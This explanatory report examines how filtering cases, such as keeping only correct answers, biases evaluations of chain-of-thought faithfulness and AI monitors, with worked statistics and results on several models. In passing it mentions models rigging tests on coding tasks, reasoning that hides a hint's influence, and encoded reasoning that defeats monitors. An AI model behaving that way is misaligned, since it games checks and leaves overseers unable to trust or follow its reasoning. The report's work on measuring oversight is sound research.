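# How the choice of cases biases evaluations of AI explanations and monitors

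## What is evaluated, and on which cases

Selection bias occurs in evaluations of AI explanations and monitors when researchers test them on an unrepresentative subset of the cases they want to draw conclusions about. An explanation is an account of how an AI system reached its output. A monitor is a person, model or classifier that reads an AI system's output, reasoning or internal activity and flags problems. Researchers typically collect hundreds or thousands of cases, check the explanation or monitor on each, and report an average. Before averaging, they often exclude some cases, such as those the model answered wrongly or those on which human raters disagreed. A filter is a rule that decides which cases count towards the reported score. It can change the score because the property it selects for may also affect how well the explanation or monitor performs.

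These scores matter for widely used AI systems. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) listed "universal monitoring of full trajectories including chains of thought" among the company's internal safeguards. A trajectory is the complete record of a model's reasoning, actions and tool results. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use in which the model operates tools. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also commits OpenAI to accepting no further decline beyond some limit unless the company finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new settings. Enforcing such a limit requires measuring how useful the reasoning is to monitors, and the result depends on the cases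 used.

### The things under test

Chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model writes down Pythagoras' theorem, calculates a hypotenuse of 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. Researchers typically score such reasoning by changing the prompt or the written steps and checking whether the answer, or the explanation of it, changes as it should.

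Other explanations describe the inside of the network. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, such as choosing the right pronoun. Researchers score a circuit by disabling the rest of the network and measuring how much of the behaviour remains. A feature is a neuron, or a direction in the network's internal activity, that researchers treat as representing a concept, and a feature description is a short phrase that names the concept, such as "legal language". To score the description, a person or a second model uses it to predict which passages of text will activate the feature, and researchers compare the predictions with the feature's actual activity. Some newer explanations are longer than a phrase. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues,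 2026) introduced a method for describing a model's internal activity in natural language.

Evaluators score a monitor by comparing its flags with labels from a grader who knows, or can work out, what the model did. The score depends heavily on what the monitor can read. OpenAI tests monitors that read only the chain of thought, only actions and outputs, or everything, and it uses the last kind for Astra in production.

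In a red-team test, people or attacking models try to get harmful help from a system. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that the attack achieved, according to a judge. Some developers instead report the share of attacks that failed.

### The measures

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. In the triangle example, suppose someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the prompt. Barez and colleagues point out that a model may copy 32 into its last step without ever mentioning the line. Its written reasoning is then unfaithful about where the number came from. Their definition of faithfulness is stricter than the one used here because it also requires the reasoning to be sound, so even an accurate account of bad reasoning counts as unfaithful. It helps to keep faithfulness and soundness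 separate, because when a definition requires both, explanations are more likely to count as faithful on the cases that the model gets right.

Nobody can observe faithfulness directly in a large model, so researchers measure stand-ins. One is compliance, which means that when an experimenter edits a task or its reasoning, the model's answer changes as the edit requires. Suppose the first step of a task gives 7 and the second step doubles it. If the experimenter overwrites the 7 with a 10, a compliant model answers 20 instead of 14. A model can get the original task right without being compliant. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) compares a rule that recomputes each step with a rule that copies the answer from a cue in the prompt. Both rules get the original task right, but only the first gets the edited one right.

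Monitorability is a property of the model and the monitor together. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from Guan and colleagues, whose test suite OpenAI also uses. They define monitorability as "a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an ...". A monitor that reads the model's reasoning may predict an influence (whether a hint in the prompt swayed the answer), a process (which theorem the model applied) or an outcome (whether the model cheated on a coding task, for example by rigging a test). Monitorability also differs from faithfulness, since reasoning in a private code could be a faithful record and still be useless to the monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats the two separately, and names illegible or encoded reasoning as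 a main way for monitorability to fail.

A monitor's recall is the share of true problems that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. If a model cheats in 20 of 100 responses and the monitor flags 15 of those, the monitor's recall is 75%. If it also flags 8 of the 80 harmless responses, its specificity is 90%. Neither rate is enough alone, since a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall. The suite by Guan and colleagues therefore multiplies the two rates to get g-mean², the square of their geometric mean, which is 0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675 in this example and zero for a monitor that flags everything.

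### One evaluation from start to finish

Pan and Pan's experiment on compliance is simple enough to follow from start to finish. Cases can drop out of the sample at each of its first four steps.

1. *Collect the prompts.* A program generates arithmetic tasks, each a small web of whole-number operations in which later values depend on earlier ones. Some cases are gone before any model has run. Questions in ordinary language never enter, because they generally have no single checkable answer after an edit, and the generator's settings (webs two to four layers deep, values from 1 to 20) fix the range of difficulty.

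2. *Run the model.* Each task goes to the model in three separate prompts: in its original form, with one intermediate value overwritten, and with a harmless edit that should leave the answer alone. Some responses come back empty or in a form that the scoring program cannot read. Where a provider's server gave different responses to the same prompt, the researchers kept the first complete one, so the others left the sample.

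3. *Label the outcomes.* A second program replays the arithmetic and supplies the right answers to the original and the edited task. Each task then gets two marks, one for whether the model answered the original correctly (C, which is 1 or 0) and one for whether it complied with the edit (A, also 1 or 0). The empty and unreadable responses force a decision here. An evaluator who counts them as non-compliant keeps them in the sample, and one who treats them as missing throws them out. Pan and Pan did the first for their main result and the second as a check, and the choice changed the size of the effect they found.

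4. *Drop some cases.* For a correct-only score, the evaluator discards every task whose original form the model got wrong. That includes tasks on which the model complied with the edit perfectly well.

5. *Average the rest.* Over all n tasks the score is ΣA / n. Over the correctly answered ones it is ΣAC / ΣC, the number of tasks both correct and compliant divided by the number correct.

A made-up sample of ten tasks shows how the fourth step can change the measured compliance rate. Suppose the model answers six tasks correctly and complies on four of those, and complies on one of the four it answers incorrectly. The same responses then give a compliance rate of 50% (five of ten) on all tasks and 67% (four of six) on the correctly answered ones.

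Tests of monitors tend to exclude cases at more stages. To test whether a monitor can detect the influence of a hint, an evaluator first has to find questions on which the hint had an influence and discard the others. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a language model called Beam, samples 30 responses to each prompt with the intervention and 30 without. Following Guan and colleagues, the report uses one set of responses to decide whether to keep a prompt and another to score it, because using the same responses for both would favour effects that chance had exaggerated. Bürger and colleagues compute a score only where adding a piece of information to the prompt raises the rate of the answer in question by more than 8 percentage points. Evaluators can also leave out whole results. OpenAI does not report a result of the hint type when fewer than a tenth of the instances show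 a detectable effect, or a result of the outcome type when the model showed the behaviour fewer than three times.

### Three places where selection happens

Evaluators can select cases when they build the dataset, when they choose training examples, or when they restrict the final denominator, which is the number of cases the score is divided by. Pan and Pan separate the three in a review of 18 papers. The distinction matters because a phrase such as "we keep only correct examples" can describe any of them, and their consequences are quite different.

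The way cases are selected for a dataset limits what anyone can learn from it. OpenAI built one set of test conversations around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally, and warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Mittal and Arike, whose benchmark Pan and Pan include in their review, started from chains of reasoning in which human labellers had approved every step, and then introduced errors. But choices like these are usually stated in the benchmark's description, and everyone who uses the benchmark works with the same selection.

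Selecting training examples changes the model or monitor under test. For example, a developer may train a model only on chains of thought that ended in a correct answer, as Wang and colleagues did in a 2023 method that Pan and Pan also review. If the model's score still covers every case in the test set, this filter has not biased the evaluation.

Restricting the denominator happens last, after the model has run and usually after somebody has seen the outcomes. It is the main concern here because the discarded cases exist and the evaluator often has enough information to score them. The filter also depends on the model's behaviour, so two models given the same test can end up being scored on different questions. The restriction is easy to miss, since it may be described in half a sentence in an appendix. It can also apply to some analyses in a paper and not others, so readers need to check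 the denominator for each one. In one paper that Pan and Pan examined, Arcuschin and colleagues use only correct responses when analysing shortcuts on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, but use all the retained pairs of questions in a separate comparison.

This report returns to dataset building later, because choosing hard questions or clearly labelled examples can introduce the same bias earlier in the process.

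### One question asked two ways

In statistics, the estimand is the exact quantity that a score estimates, including the population it refers to. The target population is all the cases that a conclusion covers. An evaluator who has not specified both can carry out every step above correctly and still report something false.

The target population for the question "how faithful is the reasoning?" is everything the model might reason about in the relevant setting, right or wrong. The question "how faithful is the reasoning behind correct answers?" narrows that population to the cases the model gets right. If compliance is used as the measure of faithfulness, the ten tasks above give 50% for the first question and 67% for the second, and both figures are correct.

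Different users need answers to different questions. A publisher of worked solutions who checks every final answer and discards the wrong ones can ignore the reasoning behind wrong answers, because no reader will see it. A developer whose monitor reads all of a model's trajectories, including failed attempts, abandoned plans and wrong answers, needs the first figure. The second would be too favorable in this example.

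The error is to measure faithfulness on a restricted set of cases and report it as faithfulness in general. Usually the number is correct, but the abstract omits a qualifier given in the methods section, so "67% on correctly answered tasks" becomes "67% faithful". Restoring the qualifier takes only a few words. Measuring the unrestricted score may be impossible, because for most tasks in ordinary language nobody can compute the answer that an edit should produce. Pan and Pan ask evaluators in that position to state the restriction and the limits of the measurement, and to report both scores wherever they can estimate both.

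Recall likewise depends on which cases are included. The share of all hint-driven answers that a monitor catches is a different estimand from the share it catches on questions where the hint had a large effect. A monitor could do well on the second because large effects leave plainer traces in the reasoning. Bürger and colleagues leave their score undefined, rather than zero or one, wherever the effect falls below their threshold, so their averages cover only strong influences and don't support conclusions about weak ones.

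## How a filter changes a result

Discarding the wrong answers in the ten-task sample raised the compliance rate from 50% to 67%. A short formula gives the size of such a change for any filter and any score. A and C stood for compliance and correctness earlier, but in the formula A is a case's score of any kind, and C is 1 if the case passes the filter and 0 if it does not.

### The size of the selection gap

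Write E for an average over all cases. The unfiltered score is then E[A] and the filtered one is E[AC] / E[C], where E[C] is the share of cases kept, P(C = 1). The selection gap is the score on the kept cases minus the score on all cases:

gap = E[AC] / E[C] − E[A]

= (E[AC] − E[A] × E[C]) / E[C]

= Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The bracket in the second line is the covariance of A and C. It is positive if high-scoring cases pass the filter more often than low-scoring ones, and negative if they pass less often. Pan and Pan derive the formula for compliance and correct answers, but the algebra does not depend on what A and C stand for or on why some cases pass. In the ten-task sample, four tasks were both correct and compliant, so the covariance is 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1. Dividing this by 0.6 gives the gap of 16.7 percentage points.

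The same gap also equals the share of cases dropped, multiplied by the difference between the average scores of the kept and dropped cases. For the ten tasks, this is 0.4 × (66.7% − 25%), or 16.7 points. This formula allows a quick check on a published result, because the two averages can differ by at most 100 points. A filter that drops 5% of cases can therefore change a percentage score by at most 5 points, while one that drops half could change it by as much as 50.

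The gap is zero whenever the covariance is zero. That happens if the filter drops nothing, if every case has the same score, or if the kept and dropped cases happen to have the same average score. Dropping cases at random gives a gap of zero on average, though the gap in any one sample will vary a little by chance. The overall gap can also be zero because two gaps cancel, for instance if the filter raises a model's average score on arithmetic and lowers it on geometry.

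### When one cause affects both

Covariance between the score and the filter often comes from a variable that affects both. Task difficulty is the obvious candidate, since a hard task may make a model more likely both to answer incorrectly and to ignore an edit to its reasoning.

Take 100 tasks, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. The model answers 90% of the easy tasks correctly and complies with the edit on 80% of them. On the hard tasks it is correct 30% of the time and compliant 40% of the time. Within each group, correctness and compliance are independent, so a correct answer to a hard task is no more likely to go with compliance than a wrong one. The expected counts are:

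| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Correct | 54 | 12 | 66 |
| Compliant | 48 | 16 | 64 |
| Correct and compliant | 43.2 | 4.8 | 48 |

The compliance rate is 64% over all tasks and 48 / 66, or 72.7%, over the correctly answered ones, a difference of 8.7 percentage points. The formula gives the same difference, since the covariance is 0.48 − 0.64 × 0.66 = 0.0576, and 0.0576 / 0.66 is about 0.087.

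Filtering to keep only correct answers raises the share of easy tasks from 60% to 82%. The compliance rate within each group stays the same, at 80% for easy tasks and 40% for hard ones.

Pan and Pan use a standard result, the law of total covariance, to separate this change of mixture from anything that happens inside the groups. If D is difficulty, then

Cov(A, C) = Cov(E[A | D], E[C | D]) + E[Cov(A, C | D)]

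The first term compares the groups' averages, and the second averages the covariance within groups. In the example, the second term is zero, so the first accounts for the whole 0.0576. With real data, the split depends on which measure of difficulty the researcher has. A large first term does not prove that difficulty caused the gap, because another variable may be correlated with difficulty.

A common cause can also lower the score. Suppose some of the tasks are famous puzzles whose answers the model has memorised. The model would tend to answer these correctly and then give the same answer after the edit, so familiarity would raise correctness and lower compliance. A correct-only score would then be too low. Filtered scores are therefore not always too high, and predicting the direction of the bias requires specifying the common cause. Chance can act like a common cause when the filter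 keeps noisy measurements because they came out large, which produces the winner's curse.

### When two causes meet

A collider is a variable with two or more causes. The name comes from diagrams of cause and effect, where the arrows from those causes meet at the variable. Selecting cases by the value of a collider can make its causes look related when they are not.

Suppose a model can reach the right answer either by working through its written reasoning or by a shortcut, such as recognising the question from its training data. Out of 100 cases, it uses the written reasoning in 50 and has a shortcut in 50, and the two are independent. So 25 cases have both routes, 25 only the reasoning, 25 only the shortcut and 25 neither. Either route gives the right answer, so 75 answers are correct.

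Over all 100 cases, the model uses its reasoning 50% of the time whether or not it has a shortcut. Among the 75 correct answers, it uses its reasoning in 25 of the 50 cases with a shortcut and in all 25 without one. The correlation between the two routes is therefore 0 over all cases but −0.5 among correct answers. This difference arises only because the filter removes the 25 cases with neither route, but a researcher who looked only at correct answers might conclude that shortcuts displace reasoning in this model.

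This is called Berkson's paradox, after a 1946 paper on hospital data by the statistician Joseph Berkson. Two unrelated diseases can each put a person in hospital, so a researcher who studies only hospital patients may find a link between the diseases that does not exist in the general population. Elwert and Winship (2014) reviewed the problem for sociologists under the name "endogenous selection bias". The course notes *Covariates* work through their Hollywood example, in which talent and beauty each help an actor to succeed. A successful actor with no talent must be beautiful, so the two qualities become related among successful actors.

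The filter also changes the average in the model example. If compliance records whether the model used its reasoning, the rate rises from 50% of all cases to 67% of correct ones. It would rise even without shortcuts, because only the 50 cases of real reasoning would then be correct, making the correct-only rate 100%. Shortcuts therefore narrow the gap between the two rates while creating the false relationship. Pan and Pan prove that, under the assumptions of this example, the gap always shrinks as shortcuts become more common. For a given rate of shortcuts, the gap is largest when the model relies on its reasoning in an intermediate share of cases. With shortcuts in half of cases, the gap peaks at 17 points, when the model relies on its reasoning about 41% of the time.

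The false relationship can also be positive. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (Nguyen, 2016) gives simple conditions for its sign. When the two routes are independent before filtering, the basic calculation uses four probabilities of a right answer: with both routes, with neither, with the reasoning alone and with the shortcut alone. It divides the product of the first two by the product of the last two. A ratio below 1 means that the routes are negatively related among correct answers, a ratio above 1 means that they are positively related, and a ratio of 1 means that they are unrelated. In the example, the ratio is (1 × 0) / (1 × 1) = 0, the most negative case possible. If the model usually needs both routes to get a hard task right, the ratio can be well above 1.

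In that second situation, a filter can even rank two models in the wrong order. Pan and Pan construct an example in which model A relies on its reasoning in 45% of cases and has a shortcut in 90%, while model B relies on its reasoning in 70% and has a shortcut in 1%. The tasks are so hard that reasoning without a shortcut succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Among correct answers, A appears to rely on its reasoning 50% of the time and B only 31%. Such a reversal requires rather extreme conditions. Pan and Pan compared B with 39,999 hypothetical rivals, and 41% of them wrongly ranked above it. When they raised the success rate of reasoning without a shortcut from 0.1% to 5%, that share fell below 4%, and at 10% only three rivals still wrongly ranked above B.

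### The aircraft that came back

In survivorship bias, the filter is survival. Researchers study only the companies, patients or machines that lasted, but draw conclusions that also cover those that did not. The usual illustration is the story of Abraham Wald, a mathematician who worked in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. In the popular version, American officers see that returning bombers have most of their bullet holes in the fuselage and propose adding armour there. Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because planes hit in the engines did not come back.

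Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, checked this against the sources and found "very little evidence for the best bits". Wald's surviving work on the subject consists of eight technical memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). They describe no confrontation with officers, and their worked examples use hypothetical data. Their closest approach to advice is a remark that the results could serve as "guides for locating protective armor". A later account by W. Allen Wallis, who ran the group, does support the central idea. Casselman reports in a postscript that, according to Wallis, the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes, and Wald assumed, on good evidence, that hits in combat fell evenly over the aircraft.

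What Wald did with this idea is more interesting than the legend. In one example, 400 planes set out and 359 return, of which 240 have no hits and 119 have between one and four. Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down every missing plane and that each new hit is as dangerous as the last. If q is the chance of surviving one hit, a plane with two hits had a chance of q² of coming back, so each such plane that did return stands for 1/q² planes that took two hits. The 160 planes that did not return unharmed must all have been hit, which gives an equation for q:

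68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is q = 0.85, so a single hit brings down 15% of planes on average.

Wald then estimates the chance of surviving a hit to each part of the plane. The engines make up 27% of the surface area but have only 19% of the hits on returning planes, while the fuselage makes up 35% of the area and has 39% of the hits. Dividing the share of hits by the share of area, and multiplying by 0.85, gives a 61% chance of surviving a hit to the engines and a 95% chance for the fuselage. A hit to the engines therefore has a 39% chance of destroying the plane and a hit to the fuselage only 5%, even though returning planes have about twice as many holes in the fuselage. In the terms of the selection gap, each hit is a case, the score is whether it struck an engine, and the filter is whether the plane survived it. The score is 19% on the kept cases and 27% on all cases,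 a gap of about −8 percentage points.

Wald could not have reached this result from the returning planes alone. He imagined a fleet of planes, each with two areas, that returned with hits on only one area. The enemy may never have hit the other area, or every hit there may have been fatal, and the damage fits both explanations equally well. To tell them apart, he needed outside information about where hits land, which he proposed to get from the spread of the enemy's guns or by firing dummy bullets at a plane. In any filtered evaluation, researchers likewise need a fact or an assumption from elsewhere to infer how the dropped cases would have scored.

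### Filtering on a consequence of the treatment

Many evaluations compare two scores rather than report one, for example with and without a change to the prompt. They assign the change to cases at random so that the two groups start out alike. A filter can bias this comparison if the change affects which cases pass.

Researchers might use the same 60 easy and 40 hard tasks to test whether an instruction to check each step makes a model's reasoning more faithful. If the instruction raises accuracy on hard tasks from 30% to 90% but has no effect on compliance, the compliance rate across all tasks is 64% with or without it, which correctly shows no effect. If the researchers keep only correct responses, the rate without the instruction is 72.7%, as before. With the instruction, 90% of both easy and hard tasks pass the filter, so the mix of tasks is the same as in the full set and the rate is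 64%. The instruction seems to have cut compliance by almost 9 percentage points, but the rate is lower only because more hard tasks pass the filter.

Random assignment does not prevent this, because it makes the groups comparable only before the filter is applied. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018) made this point to political scientists, who often drop participants for failing an attention check given after the treatment. Schneider (2020), following Elwert and Winship with ten examples from economic history, likewise warns that in most cases randomisation cannot overcome collider bias. Researchers can avoid the problem by filtering only on things that the treatment could not have changed. For example, if they list the hard tasks before running the model and compare results only on those tasks, the comparison is still fair, though it applies only to hard tasks.

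The problem also affects comparisons between models. If two models match each other's compliance rates on both easy and hard tasks, but one solves more of the hard tasks, their correct-only scores will differ. In this example, the more capable model will look less faithful.

### A changed sample and a changed measure

A score can also be wrong because researchers judged the cases badly, and this needs a different remedy. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows how large this effect can be on a fixed set of cases. Young gave 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, then collected the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer and checked whether the written reasoning in each case acknowledged the hint.

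Three classifiers checked the same cases for an acknowledgement of the hint. A program that searches for 38 patterns of wording, such as "the professor suggested", found one in 74.4% of them. When a panel of three language models also voted on the cases that the program had missed, the rate rose to 82.6%. The rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. The ranking of the tested models also depended on the classifier. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the program and panel together, and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4.

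Much of the disagreement came from hints that appealed to a person's opinion. In 883 of 2,034 such cases, the program and panel found an acknowledgement where Claude did not, and the reverse happened in two cases. Young attributes this to differences in strictness, because a model can mention a hint without treating it as a reason. Testing more cases of the same kind would not show which standard is right.

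The classifiers in this comparison gave different marks over the same denominator, whereas a filter changes the denominator but not the marks. Pan and Pan point out that a perfect classifier applied only to correct answers still gives a filtered score, and that a lax classifier is still lax when applied to every case, so fixing one problem does not fix the other. Young's data are also filtered, because they include only cases in which the hint changed the answer. All three classifiers were applied to these filtered cases, so comparing them cannot show the filter's effect.

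*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of validity. The categories were developed for studies of how to train large models, but they also apply here. Construct validity concerns whether a measurement matches the idea in the research question, and Young's classifiers put this in doubt. External validity concerns whether a finding carries over to the setting the researchers care about, and a filter on a single score threatens it. A filter on a consequence of the treatment threatens internal validity, because the measured difference no longer reflects a genuine effect. Statistical validity concerns the noise in a finite sample, and this is the only one of the four problems that shrinks as the sample grows. With ten thousand tasks like those in the example, the correct-only score of 72.7% would be very precise but still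 8.7 points too high for the full set.

### Repairs and their assumptions

The simplest fix is to score every case. In the example, this gives 64% without any statistical adjustment, and Pan and Pan recommend it wherever somebody can work out the right response to an edit for both correct and incorrect answers. It assumes that the score means the same thing on the cases the filter would have dropped, which is questionable. If a model gets the original task wrong and the edited one right, it may have followed the edit faithfully after an unrelated mistake, or it may have changed its answer by coincidence. If coincidences are common, the all-case score will overstate faithfulness. In other evaluations the missing scores do not exist, for example because people check only the cases that a monitor flagged, which leads to verification bias.

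Inverse-probability weighting uses only the kept cases and counts each one more heavily the less likely it was to pass the filter. In the example, an easy task passes with probability 0.9, so each of the 54 correct easy tasks counts as 1/0.9, or 1.11 tasks. A hard task passes with probability 0.3, so each of the 12 correct hard tasks counts as 3.33. The weights restore the original mixture of 60 easy and 40 hard tasks. The compliant tasks add up to 43.2 × 1.11 + 4.8 × 3.33 = 64 out of 100, so the score is 64% again. Wald's equation for q also counts each returning plane more heavily the less likely it was to return.

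The correction makes the result somewhat less precise. Twelve tasks now carry 40% of the total weight, so the 66 kept tasks are only as informative as 50 equally weighted ones.

Weighting the kept cases corrects for the filter only if three things are true. The researcher must know, or estimate well, each case's chance of passing the filter. Among cases with the same measured characteristics, the kept and dropped ones must have the same average score. Every kind of case must also have some chance of passing.

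The second condition fails when an unmeasured cause remains. If nobody recorded difficulty, every task gets the same weight and the score stays at 72.7%. A rough measure removes only part of the gap. Suppose a researcher has only a label for short and long tasks, and the label matches the true difficulty for 80% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones. Weighting by the label gives 70.5%, which removes a quarter of the gap. Pan and Pan weighted by the number of operations in each task on a real model and removed 23% to 34% of the gap, depending on how they estimated the weights.

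Weighting can even increase the bias. In the collider example, half of all cases used the written reasoning, and the correct-only score was 67%. Suppose the researcher knows which cases had a shortcut and weights by that. Cases with a shortcut always pass, so these 50 count once each, and 25 of them used the reasoning. Cases without a shortcut pass half the time, so the 25 that passed count double, and all of them used the reasoning. The weighted score is (25 + 50) / 100 = 75%, further from the truth than the unweighted score. No weight based on the shortcut can correct this, because among cases without a shortcut, use of the reasoning, which is what the researcher wants to measure, determines which ones pass. In *Using inverse probability weighting to address post-outcome collider bias*, Breen and Ermisch work out when weighting removes or reduces this kind of bias in linear models.

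The third condition fails when the filter removes a whole kind of case. If the model got every hard task wrong, the correct answers would all come from easy tasks and the score would be 80%. Weighting could not correct the score to 64%, because there would be no hard tasks to weight. If the model got one hard task in a hundred right, the method would work in principle, but each remaining hard task would count a hundred times, so a single response could change the result substantially.

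Worst-case bounds avoid these assumptions but give a range instead of a single number. Of the 100 tasks, 66 passed the filter and 48 of those were compliant. If none of the 34 dropped tasks was compliant, the rate over all tasks is 48%. If all of them were, it is 82%. The true rate must lie between these bounds, which a researcher can calculate only if they know how many cases the filter dropped. The width of the range equals the share of cases dropped, so the method is informative when a filter drops few cases and nearly useless when it drops many.

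An extra assumption can narrow the range. If we assume that the dropped cases were no more compliant on average than the kept ones, the upper end falls from 82% to 72.7%. Wald took this approach for another hypothetical mission. He was unwilling to assume that every hit was equally dangerous, so he assumed only that the chance of surviving each further hit was between 80% and 90% of the chance of surviving the one before. This put the chance of surviving a first hit between 84% and 97%.

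Bounds are also useful for checking whether a comparison between models is meaningful. Suppose a second model answers 90 of the same 100 tasks correctly and complies on 63 of those. Its correct-only score is 70%, a little below the first model's 72.7%. But its range of 63% to 73% lies entirely inside the first model's range of 48% to 82%, so the correct answers alone are not enough to determine which model is more compliant.

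## Keeping only correct answers when testing written reasoning

In invented examples, a correct-only filter can raise a compliance rate, lower it or leave it unchanged. To measure the filter's effect on real models, Pan and Pan gave six models arithmetic tasks in August 2026 and scored every case, including those the filter would have dropped.

### Scoring the tasks that the filter drops

Pan and Pan score the models on two of the three versions of each task, the original and the one with an overwritten value. They use the third version, which has a harmless edit (the placebo), only to check the tasks.

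Pan and Pan can score compliance even on tasks that the model first got wrong, because the program computes the right answer to the edited task without using the model's original answer. In the earlier example, overwriting a 7 with a 10 changes the right answer from 14 to 20. A model that wrongly answers 13 to the original task still complies if it answers 20 to the edited one.

A drawback of this design is that it doesn't edit a chain of thought the model itself wrote. The model receives each version as a separate task and never sees its earlier reasoning. Compliance here means solving the edited task, and a model that is good at arithmetic will tend to solve both versions. But compliance is not the same as accuracy on the original tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, answered 79% of the original tasks correctly but only 44% of the edited ones, even though the edit gives away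 one step of the calculation.

### The gap in four models

Four of the six models made mistakes on the original tasks. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals for the gap, in percentage points.

| Model | Tasks | Correct | Compliant, all tasks | Compliant, correct only | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | +1.6 [−3.4, +6.6] |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | +2.4 [−2.6, +7.2] |
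| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | +7.4 [+4.3, +10.4] |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | +6.0 [+0.2, +11.8] |

The result for GLM-5.3 follows from four counts. The model was correct and compliant on 299 tasks, correct but not compliant on 216, wrong but compliant on 208, and neither on 277. Its compliance rate is (299 + 208) / 1,000, or 50.7%, over all tasks and 299 / 515, or 58.1%, over the correctly answered ones. On the 485 tasks that the filter drops, the rate is 208 / 485, or 42.9%. The filter raises the compliance rate by 7.4 points because it drops just under half of the tasks, and the rate on those is about 15 points lower than on the tasks it keeps.

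All four gaps are positive, but the intervals for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro include zero. The runs for those two models were too small to show that the filter is harmless for them. Pan and Pan estimate that they would need more than 5,000 tasks to reliably detect a gap of GLM-5.2's size, and they had 100. In their planned main test, which pools the four models, the odds of compliance were 1.7 times as high on correctly answered tasks, with a p-value below one in a million. Most of this evidence comes from GLM-5.3. Without that model, the association remains, but the p-value rises to 0.025.

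The other two models, Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, got every readable answer right, so the filter dropped nothing and their gap had to be zero. GLM-5.3 also had no gap on a set of logic circuits, where it was 99.5% accurate. The filter therefore matters most on tests that a model often fails, and so far Pan and Pan have been able to measure its effect only on arithmetic.

Pan and Pan count missing and unreadable answers, which made up 87 of the 1,600 cases, as non-compliant. When they dropped these cases instead, every gap shrank: from 7.4 to 7.1 points for GLM-5.3, from 6.0 to 5.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 2.4 to 2.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 1.6 to 0.9 for GLM-5.2. For GLM-5.3, 41 of the 72 unreadable cases were tasks the model also got wrong. Counting such cases as non-compliant lowers the all-task rate more than the correct-only rate, which widens the gap.

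### How much of the gap difficulty explains

Difficulty is the obvious suspect for a common cause. Pan and Pan's measure of it is the number of operations in the task that an experimenter could edit. These are the results for GLM-5.3:

| Editable operations | Tasks | Correct | Compliant, all tasks | Compliant, correct only | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 75% | 92.2% | 94.2% | +2.0 |
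| 2 | 104 | 66% | 75.0% | 73.9% | −1.1 |
| 3 | 232 | 56% | 37.9% | 40.8% | +2.8 |
| 5 | 223 | 51% | 42.6% | 49.6% | +7.0 |
| 7 | 100 | 42% | 32.0% | 40.5% | +8.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 36% | 41.5% | 50.0% | +8.5 |
| 11 | 103 | 30% | 55.3% | 61.3% | +6.0 |

Tasks with one or two operations make up 22% of the full set but 30% of the correctly answered tasks, and they have by far the highest compliance rates. This change in the mix of tasks accounts for 3.1 of the 7.4 points, or 42.8% of the gap, with an interval from 27% to 69%. The other 4.2 points arise among tasks with the same number of operations. In most rows of the table, GLM-5.3 complied more often on the tasks it had answered correctly, and Pan and Pan do not know why.

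The operation count is a rough guide to difficulty. Accuracy falls steadily as operations are added, but compliance is higher at eleven operations than at three, five, seven or eight. Pan and Pan suggest that the largest tasks may be long sequences, which can be easier to follow than branching ones, or that chance explains the rise. When they grouped the same tasks by how far the edit moved the right answer, the share of the gap that the grouping accounted for fell to 26.6%. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the operation count accounts for 21.9% of the gap, but the interval runs from −39% to 112%, so the estimate is almost uninformative. To show that difficulty caused any part of the gap, researchers would have to vary difficulty while holding everything else fixed.

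Reweighting the correct answers by operation count gives a similar result. It lowers GLM-5.3's correct-only score from 58.1% to 56.4% if a smooth curve relates operation count to accuracy, and to 55.5% if each row of the table has its own accuracy. The all-task rate is 50.7%, so the two versions close 23% and 34% of the gap, the figures given earlier. Even the better version falls short of 42.8% because it restores the original mixture of tasks, in which the harder rows, with their larger gaps, count for more. Pan and Pan could see that the correction had largely failed only because they had also scored the dropped tasks.

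### A theory of shortcuts

Pan and Pan also generalise the earlier example of a model with two routes to the right answer, its written reasoning and a shortcut. They assume that the model complies with an edit exactly when it relies on its reasoning. Let r be the share of cases in which it does so, g₁ its chance of a correct answer in those cases, and g₀ its chance of a correct answer in the others. Then

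gap = r(1 − r)(g₁ − g₀) / (r g₁ + (1 − r) g₀)

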